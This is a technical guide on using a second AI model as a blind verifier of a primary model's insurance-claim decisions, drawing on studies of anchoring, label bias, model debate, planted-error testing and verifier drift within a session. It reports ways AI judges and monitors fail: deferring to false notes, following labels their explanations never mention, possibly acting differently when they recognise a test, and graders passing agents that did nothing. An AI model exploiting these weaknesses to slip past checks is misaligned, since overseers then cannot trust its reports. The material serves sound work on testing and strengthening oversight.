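The idea of calling in a person when two AI systems disagree predates today's language models. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) tested it with two separately trained programs that identify the main object in a photograph. The programs disagreed on 11,645 test images (23.3%). Fridman and colleagues assumed that a person would look at each of these images and always be right.

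An error meant that the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The primary program's error rate fell from 8.0% to 2.8%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen images to a person would have reduced it only to 6.2%, so the disagreements were useful for identifying difficult images. For the single best guess, the error rate fell from 25.2% to 10.7%. If the person had been right 90% of the time instead of always, that rate would have fallen to about 13%.

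Fridman and colleagues also compared the steering of Tesla's Autopilot with a second network's. Their software warned the driver if the average gap between the two over one second exceeded about 3.3 degrees. It distinguished the moments around a handover to the driver from other moments with 90.4% accuracy.

That test used equal numbers of both kinds of moment, but the moments around a handover made up less than 3% of the 420 hours of driving in the study. At that rate and with the same accuracy, roughly four out of five warnings would have been false alarms, much as most disagreements with a weak verifier are the verifier's mistakes.

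*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system, built at Stanford, that monitors a commercial AI program that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Five submodels read each scan in parallel with the commercial program, and software counts how many agree with it. The table shows the results for 2,919 scans.

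| | Primary model right | Primary model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five submodels agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that the method failed to detect an error in only 4% of all scans. The primary model was wrong on 592 scans, and all five submodels agreed with it on 138 of them, so unanimous agreement hid 23% of its errors. Most of those 138 scans showed either very faint bleeding or something that looked like bleeding, which misled all six models.

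When the primary model reported bleeding, the system advised less confidence if two or fewer submodels agreed. When the primary model reported no bleeding, the system advised less confidence only if none agreed.

Even with this stricter rule, the warnings about "no bleeding" results weren't worthwhile where bleeding was rare. When 5% of patients had a bleed, the primary model was already right about 98% of these results. Correcting the flagged errors would have raised accuracy by a relative 0.41%, while 1.4% of the results would have triggered a false alarm. For the same reason, an insurer should test its rule on the mix of claims it receives.

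Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) proposes that policymakers consider requiring vendors of medical AI to monitor their products after release.

### What the arbiter should see

The arbiter needs the raw data, the decision rules and both answers with their reasons. Seeing an earlier answer could bias the verifier towards it, but this risk is smaller for the arbiter, which sees two answers that conflict. The differences between the answers also show the arbiter what to check, such as the two start dates in the burst-pipe claim.

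The arbiter should not know which answer came first. The first answer easily becomes the default, because accepting it ends the review, while rejecting it means telling a colleague or supplier that their system was wrong. Similarly, in the firearms study, conclusions proposed by higher-status examiners were more likely to become final.

Labels can influence language models too. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of texts labeled with invented dates. On one dataset, how often it chose a text differed by 16 percentage points depending on whether the text was labeled 2025 or 1950. For a Gemini model, the difference was only 4 points. The models' explanations never mentioned the labels, so reading an arbiter's reasons would not reveal this kind of bias.

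Labels such as "primary model" and "verifier" may have a different effect from dates, but the insurer can easily replace them with "A" and "B". The insurer should also put both answers into the same format, because style and length can reveal which model wrote them.

*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) gives a thorough example of blinding. Two people judged 41 contested specifications that AI agents had written from engineering briefs. The second person received them in random order under neutral identifiers, without the model providers' names, the agents' messages, the first person's verdicts, or number formats that could have identified the provider.

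The two people agreed on 33 of the 41. If there were two possible verdicts and their mistakes were unrelated, their accuracy *a* would satisfy

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 33/41,

which gives about 89%. An arbiter who is right 90% of the time is therefore a reasonable assumption, but it is not a cautious one.

Hiding the order discards some information. With the weak verifier, an arbiter who always sided with the primary model would be right in 92.5% of disagreements. But that arbiter would never correct an error, so the insurer would be paying for a check that could not change a decision.

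### A person, a third model or the safer action

A person is the best arbiter when the decision matters and there are few disagreements, but people make mistakes too. Almost all of Romanov and colleagues' models disagreed with the human-made reference data in the same places, and the reference turned out to be wrong in several of them. So the claims handler should record the page that settled each dispute, so someone else can check it.

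A third model is cheaper and can be used in several ways. In *CLEV* (2025), it gives a verdict without relying on the other two, and the majority wins. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), it sees both earlier assessments but decides only the disputed ones, which made up 9.5% of 15,998 items. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), GPT-6 Astra checked the disputed labels for 40 of 257 papers against the papers themselves. This last method suits the insurance claims best because the third model goes back to the evidence.

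The main weakness of a third model is that it may share the other two models' errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. Disputed claims are also likely to be harder than average, so a model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will settle them.

Suppose that all three models are wrong on 10% of claims and every pair has an error correlation of 0.5. If claims vary in difficulty according to a beta distribution, a standard way to model such correlation, all three are wrong on

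1,000 × 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.7 = 38.5 claims.

The third model is then wrong on 33 of the 90 disputed claims, so it is right on only 63% of them, compared with 90% of all claims.

The third model should not be either of the first two, since *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models favoured their own outputs when judging. It should judge each dispute twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and a person should settle the dispute if the verdict changes. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four models compared pairs of responses. When swapping the order changed the verdict, the original verdict matched the reference only 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the order made no difference, it matched 60% to 69% of the time.

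If one model concludes that the evidence conflicts, that verdict should not be discarded just because other models disagree. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 fact-checks in which a panel of three models had chosen a side although the evidence was mixed. In 13 of them, one model had declined to choose and the other two outvoted it.

The third option is to take the safer action whenever the models disagree. This takes no extra review time, but it works only if one action is clearly safer. The insurer might decide that wrongly refusing a family is worse than wrongly paying one, and pay every disputed claim. The table compares the errors left among the 1,000 claims, assuming that the insurer should refuse half of the disputed ones.

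| How the insurer settles disagreements | Unrelated errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A person who is right 90% of the time | 28 | 64 |
| A third model as accurate as the first two | 28 | 88 |
| Pay every disputed claim | 100 | 100 |

Paying every disputed claim leaves as many errors as having no check, but fewer of them are wrongful refusals and more are payments the insurer did not owe. A claim is wrongly refused only when both models wrongly reject it. If half of all errors are wrongful refusals, their number falls from 50 to 5 when the two models' errors are unrelated, and to about 28 when the errors are correlated. The Dutch breast screening programme similarly recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed.

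A temporary safe action is often better than a final one. The insurer could pay for emergency repairs straight away and leave the rest of the claim for a person to decide.

### Letting the models discuss it

The two models could also read each other's reasons and try to agree, but agreement after a discussion is not good evidence that the answer is right.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other copies' answers, and seeing those answers with full reasoning. The comparison with reconsidering alone matters because models often change their answers without any help, and here they changed 37% of them.

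In 487 cases, a copy kept its answer under the first two conditions and switched to another copy's answer only after reading the full reasoning. The switches had the following results:

| Result of the switch | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer became right | 146 | 30% |
| A right answer became wrong | 166 | 34% |
| One wrong answer replaced another | 175 | 36% |

Across all the disputed questions, individual answers were right 45.9% of the time after discussion with full reasoning, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, and discussion used 57% more tokens.

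These results may understate how much discussion could help with an insurance claim. Nearly half of the copies that were wrong, and stayed wrong when reconsidering alone, had no peer with the correct answer. But when two models disagree about whether to pay, one of them is right. Hao and colleagues found that when a correct answer was available, helpful switches were more common than harmful ones, by about 8 percentage points after adjusting for how many peers supported each answer. They tested only one round of discussion, mostly with copies of a single older model.

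More rounds of debate do not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), copies of the small model Qwen2.5 7B debated for five rounds. Between the first and last rounds, their average accuracy fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic and from 54% to 49% on arithmetic. It rose by one percentage point on common-sense questions.

Telling models who is speaking can worsen the outcome of a debate between them. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) gives examples of models that reached a correct conclusion and then deferred to another model. When the prompt did not identify the speakers, the models gave more weight to the arguments.

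If the insurer lets its models discuss a claim, the arbiter can draw a list of disputed points from the discussion, but agreement between the models should not be enough to decide the claim.

### Challenging the reasons after the blind answer

A more structured exchange may be useful once the verifier's blind answer is in storage. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had one model defend an answer while a second model questioned it. In the terms used here, the first is the primary model and the second a sighted verifier. The exchange works as follows:

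1. The primary model gives its answer and breaks the argument into three to five claims that the verifier can check separately.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks weakest.
3. The primary model defends the challenged claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again. After a fixed number of challenges, the exchange ends in rejection.

In the burst pipe case, one of the primary model's claims would be that nobody returned to the house between 2 January and 14 February. The verifier could request the sentence in the letter that supports this, and the primary model would have to check the letter again.

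Sedoc and colleagues tested the method on 198 difficult science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned them. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without change, and 84.2% of these were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest.

Asking Sonnet the same question eight times was a better filter on its own. Sonnet gave the same answer every time on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. But the two methods caught different errors. Sonnet was consistently wrong on 12 questions, and the challenges led to a rejection or a changed answer on eight of them. The challenges also led to a rejection or a changed answer on 27 questions that Sonnet had consistently got right, so someone would have had to review 35 answers to find eight errors.

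This suggests that challenges could be useful when the two blind answers match, since those claims never go to arbitration. For example, the insurer could challenge the reasons for the largest refusals that both answers support, and send a claim to a person if its reasons fail the challenge. Sedoc and colleagues did not test challenges after a blind check, so the insurer would have to measure the benefit on claims with known answers.

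The verifier also has to understand the subject. On a much harder set of questions, the Sonnet answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right only 15.2% of the time, compared with about 22% for the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it could not evaluate. When GPT-5.5 defended its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned them, the accepted answers were right 59% of the time and the others 31%.

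## Testing whether the check is blind and catches errors

A check that is meant to be blind may not be blind in practice. At the children's hospital in Sydney, the policy required independent checks, but nurses primed nearly all of them. An insurer should therefore test its own check in three steps. First, it should search the verifier's inputs for traces of the primary model's answer, because a leak would distort the results of the other two steps. Next, it should measure how much that answer would sway the verifier. Finally, it should plant errors in routine work and count how many the whole process catches.

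### Searching the verifier's inputs

The insurer should search the exact text and files that reached the verifier, because the software that fills in a prompt template can add a revealing status field that the template itself doesn't show. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) mentions other common sources of hints, such as a note from an earlier reviewer, a label from a cheaper first screening, or a scoring guide written with a particular failure in mind. In tests of models that judge whether AI agents have completed a task, even a remark from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

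Comparing two versions of the verifier's file is a safer way to find leaks than searching for words such as "refuse", which will miss any leak that nobody thought of. The file is built twice for the same claim, once after the primary model has recommended paying and once after it has recommended refusing, and software compares the two versions character by character. Any difference other than timestamps is a possible leak. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) used automated comparisons of finished prompts to make sure that the task itself was identical in every condition of the experiment.

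This comparison covers only what the verifier has at the start, and a verifier with search tools could find the answer later. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) describes earlier experiments that placed hints in tool results, grading programs and files, including an index file that a model could find by listing a folder. The insurer should log everything the verifier opens, and try to open the draft refusal letter with the verifier's access rights.

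A label can sway a verifier that never mentions it, so reading the verifier's explanations is not enough to rule this out. A model that does mention the label may also follow it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented dates to pairs of texts. Two of the six models they tested mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but the dates still changed those models' choices by more than 30 percentage points.

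### Running the verifier blind and sighted

For the second test, the insurer collects claims that it knows the primary model got wrong. It runs the verifier on each claim with the raw data alone, then in a new session with the same file plus the primary model's answer. It counts how often the verifier gives the same wrong answer:

- shared mistakes = Pr(same wrong answer | blind)
- anchoring = Pr(same wrong answer | sighted) − Pr(same wrong answer | blind)

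Suppose that 100 such claims produce these results:

| | Sighted run repeats the error | Sighted run does not |
|---|---|---|
| Blind run repeats the error | 28 | 2 |
| Blind run does not | 20 | 50 |

The verifier repeats 30% of the errors when blind and 48% when sighted. Shared mistakes account for the 30%, and anchoring for the extra 18 points. Because both runs use the same claims, the uncertainty in the difference depends mainly on the 22 claims where the runs disagree. The 95% interval is

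18 ± 1.96√(20 + 2 − 18²/100) = 18 ± 8.5 percentage points.

Using 100 different claims for each version would widen this to about ±13 points.

A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. Brown and colleagues ran each judge three times with a hint and three times without, and took the majority verdict from each set of three. This reduces random variation but does not remove it, so the insurer should also compare two sets of blind runs to see how much they differ.

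The judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment could inspect the agents' work with their own tools. They also received a false note that an expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the model and the kind of task, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge got right without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, then failed the agent anyway. In about 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Judges therefore need to be blinded even when they can inspect the raw data.

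On four of the five sets of tasks, false reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success did. The insurer should include both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments in its test, since the verifier may resist one kind of error better than the other.

Brown and colleagues argue against hiding earlier verdicts. In one test, the note led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to correct 30% of the verdicts it had got wrong. They would prefer judges that accept a note only when the evidence supports it, but none of the four remedies they tried achieved this. A blind check keeps some of the benefit of showing earlier verdicts, since the arbiter still sees the first answer.

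### Five versions of a cue

The paired test can include other kinds of hint. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models which of two summaries was better, and changed only the labels naming each summary's supposed source. The table shows their five conditions and how an insurer could adapt them.

| Condition | What the judge saw | Equivalent for an insurance claim |
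|---|---|---|
| Blind | No labels | The raw data alone |
| True | One summary labelled as a language model's, the other as an older program's | The correct first answer |
| Flipped | The same labels, swapped | A wrong first answer |
| Placebo | Official-looking labels with no useful information | A note that someone has processed the file, without the result |
| Revealed after | Swapped labels, then the original ones, with a chance to revise | A wrong first answer, then the correct one |

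In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries, so even the "true" labels were correct for only one summary in each pair. Using one model also made the summaries nearly equal in quality. When two people compared 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

The next table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1, which had the language-model label in the "true" condition. The last two columns show how often the judge changed its verdict after the reveal.

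| Judge | Blind | True | Placebo | Changed: direct verdict | Changed: locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 96% | 85% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 68% | 78% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 23% | 83% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 92% | 82% | 15% |

The placebo labels influenced three of the judges almost as much as the "true" labels did, and pushed Qwen in the opposite direction. An insurer should therefore look for changes in either direction. The main text and the appendix give different interpretations of the flipped condition, so its results are not a sound basis for a conclusion.

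With locked evidence, the judges first wrote notes with quotations from the texts, then scored the summaries using only those notes. Asking judges to reason about the same criteria without locking the notes did not help, and they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts after the reveal.

Locking the evidence may help less with insurance claims, because the judges that used it called most pairs ties, and a decision to pay or refuse doesn't allow a tie. Judges giving a direct verdict always picked a winner. Tapwal and colleagues also tested only summaries and gave no confidence intervals.

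### Planting errors in routine work

The third test covers the whole process. The insurer takes a closed claim with a known answer, stores a wrong recommendation as if the primary model had made it, and sends the claim through the usual steps. The error counts as caught only if the comparison flags it and the arbiter corrects it. Someone outside the claims team has to keep a list of the planted errors and stop any letter or payment from going out for these claims.

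If the process catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could still be well above or below 80%. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of errors and *z* = 1.96, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

This gives about 71% to 87%. Catching 8 of 10 would give 49% to 94%, and catching 400 of 500 would give 76% to 83%. An insurer whose check catches 8 of 10 planted errors therefore can't rule out that it would catch only half of them in a larger test.

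The test also needs correct recommendations, because a verifier that always disagreed would catch every planted error. When Kumar and colleagues' judge was given a source from the wrong question, it made more false complaints but also found more of the errors, 76% instead of 61%. Judged by the catch rate alone, the wrong source would have looked like an improvement. The insurer should therefore always report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate together. It should also count "unable to decide" separately, since a verifier could avoid mistakes by giving that answer to every difficult claim.

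### Why planted errors may be easier to catch

A blind check can catch most planted errors but miss most real ones. Suppose again that each model gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, with an error correlation of 0.5. If the insurer plants wrong recommendations on randomly chosen claims, the verifier disagrees with 90% of them, because it gets 90% of claims right. But it disagrees with only 45% of the primary model's own errors, because those tend to fall on claims the verifier also gets wrong.

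When the verifier reviews a memo, the wording of a planted error can also make it easier to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, using contradictions that a language model had inserted. All the systems did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones.

Errors planted to test the checker can look natural and still differ from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 164 of 196 machine-made faulty programs for students' work. But the machine-made errors were less varied than the students' and were mostly textbook mistakes in conditions and boundaries.

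Reviewers are especially likely to miss omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also found this with errors planted in chains of reasoning. A test made up mostly of invented facts would overstate how well a reviewer catches errors, so the insurer should report the catch rate for each type of error.

Planted errors are still useful when real ones are rare or hard to label. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) uses them to test a judge of security analyses because natural reasoning errors lack reliable labels. The insurer can add past mistakes found through complaints or audits. Complaints alone would give a skewed sample, because families complain about wrongful refusals but rarely about payments they were not owed.

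### Houston's disguised samples

The Houston Forensic Science Center has planted test cases among real ones since 2015. That December, it announced that analysts in three of its nine disciplines no longer knew whether they were working on a real case or a test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). A separate quality division prepared most of the samples, invented names and addresses, and submitted requests in the names of police officers who had agreed to this. By 2018, the laboratory aimed for the tests to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework.

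According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, the laboratory submitted 973 cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018 and completed 901, all satisfactorily. The 901 include 40 blind verifications, which the examiners knew about. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861 (about 6%) as tests.

Small details gave the test samples away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat to be a police officer's, several kits had consecutive case numbers, and some fired bullets and cartridge cases looked too clean. The laboratory offered analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess, then used their reasons to make later tests harder to spot. An insurer could ask its claims handlers to report files that look artificial. It should build test claims from real closed files and change as little as possible.

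The tests also exposed problems outside the analysts' scientific judgement. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination, so the laboratory added a third person to look for it. A test of the analysts alone would not have found this oversight.

A laboratory can count a blind test result as satisfactory even when the examiner did not find the right answer. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 firearms test cases disguised as ordinary casework. The examiners made no false matches and never wrongly ruled out a match. But they answered "inconclusive" for 119 of 386 true matches (31%) and 106 of 143 true non-matches (74%), and the laboratory counted these answers as satisfactory. It had deliberately included difficult samples, so the inconclusive rates may be higher than in ordinary casework.

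People may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Nicholas Scurich and colleagues reanalysed the Houston data in *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025) and found that examiners who had spotted a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive", according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*. Only three of the 11 examiners had spotted tests, other researchers dispute the conclusion, and the journal has opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. A verifier that recognises an artificial claim might also become more cautious, and the test would then be a poor guide to how it handles real claims.

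### How a verifier can change during a session

A verifier that passes these tests in a new session may behave differently after it has handled other cases. There are two ways this can happen. Its threshold for objecting may shift, or it may become worse at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such judgements, separates the two. Let *H* be the catch rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

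- ability to tell right from wrong: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- threshold for objecting: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means that the verifier needs more convincing before it objects. In this invented example, the catch rate falls by a similar amount for two different reasons:

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
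| Start of the session | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Later, with a higher threshold | 82% | 5% | 2.56 | 0.36 |
| Later, with less ability | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether earlier work left in the context changes a verifier in either way. Three open models checked solutions to maths problems. In some runs, the context already contained an exchange in which the model had audited and repaired a solution to a different problem. In others, it contained an exchange of similar length unrelated to auditing.

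The earlier audit and repair lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the unrelated exchange in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings. Compared with no earlier exchange, the threshold for objecting rose in all 15 combinations, and in 13 the rise was statistically significant. The change in *d*′ was not significant in any combination, but the experiment was only half as sensitive to changes in *d*′, so it could have missed a small improvement.

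For Ministral 3 14B, the false-alarm rate fell from 69.1% to 62.6% and the catch rate from 96.9% to 95.7%. These rates give a *d*′ of 1.37 before and 1.40 after, and a *c* of −1.18 before and −1.02 after. The model's threshold for objecting rose, but its ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones barely changed.

The shift helped here because the models had been flagging errors too often. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 simply wrong. A verifier that already flagged errors too rarely would miss more of them after the same shift. When two of the models could reason before answering, their false-alarm rates were much lower to begin with, and the higher threshold did not clearly improve overall accuracy.

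The direction of the shift may depend on the model and the earlier conversation. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models that barely responded to changes in framing, and one raised more false alarms after the audit and repair. They also cite a 2026 study by Temkit in which models' judgements drifted towards the tone of the preceding conversation, especially when that tone was negative. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment, an earlier audit that had found a real error made Ministral even less likely to object.

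The experiment used a single earlier exchange, so it does not show what happens over hundreds of claims. The insurer can avoid the problem by starting a new session for each claim and having a different session make any repairs. If it has to reuse sessions, it should plant incorrect and correct recommendations early and late in each session, and compare *d*′ and *c* between the two positions.

### Failed runs and other warning signs

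If the verifier's answer is cut off or blank and the software records this as "no objection", the claim passes unchecked. The insurer should test for this by sending a blank answer through the system. *Veritas* (2026) used a similar test on programs that grade AI agents. For 24 of the 146 tasks in one set, the database comparison passed an agent that had done nothing.

Leaving failed runs out of the results can also mislead. One comparison of Song's data had to exclude a failed session. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's tests with reasoning, 7 to 27 of the 3,720 answers in each condition were cut off, and the failures were not random. If an insurer's longest claims fail most often, dropping them makes the check look better than it is. Failed runs need their own status and a second attempt, and a person should handle any claim that fails again.

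| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The models agree on nearly every claim | A leak, shared mistakes, or two accurate models | Search the inputs, then run the paired test on known errors |
| Agreement jumps after a software update | A new field reveals the answer, or failed runs count as agreement | Compare the verifier's files for "pay" and "refuse", and send a blank answer |
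| The verifier repeats known errors only when sighted | Anchoring | Keep the first answer hidden until the verifier's answer is stored |
| The verifier repeats known errors even when blind | Shared weaknesses or a faulty record | Try a different verifier or another source of evidence |
| The check catches planted errors but misses those found through complaints | The planted errors are too easy | Test on the primary model's past mistakes |
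| Catches and false alarms rise together | A lower threshold for objecting | Compare *d*′ and *c* before calling it an improvement |
| Objections become rarer during a session | A higher threshold, or less ability to spot errors | Start a new session for each claim |
| "Unable to decide" becomes common | Missing documents, or test claims that look artificial | Check the files and count these answers separately |
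| Approvals have no stored answer or reasons | Failed runs recorded as approvals | Reopen the claims and run the check again |
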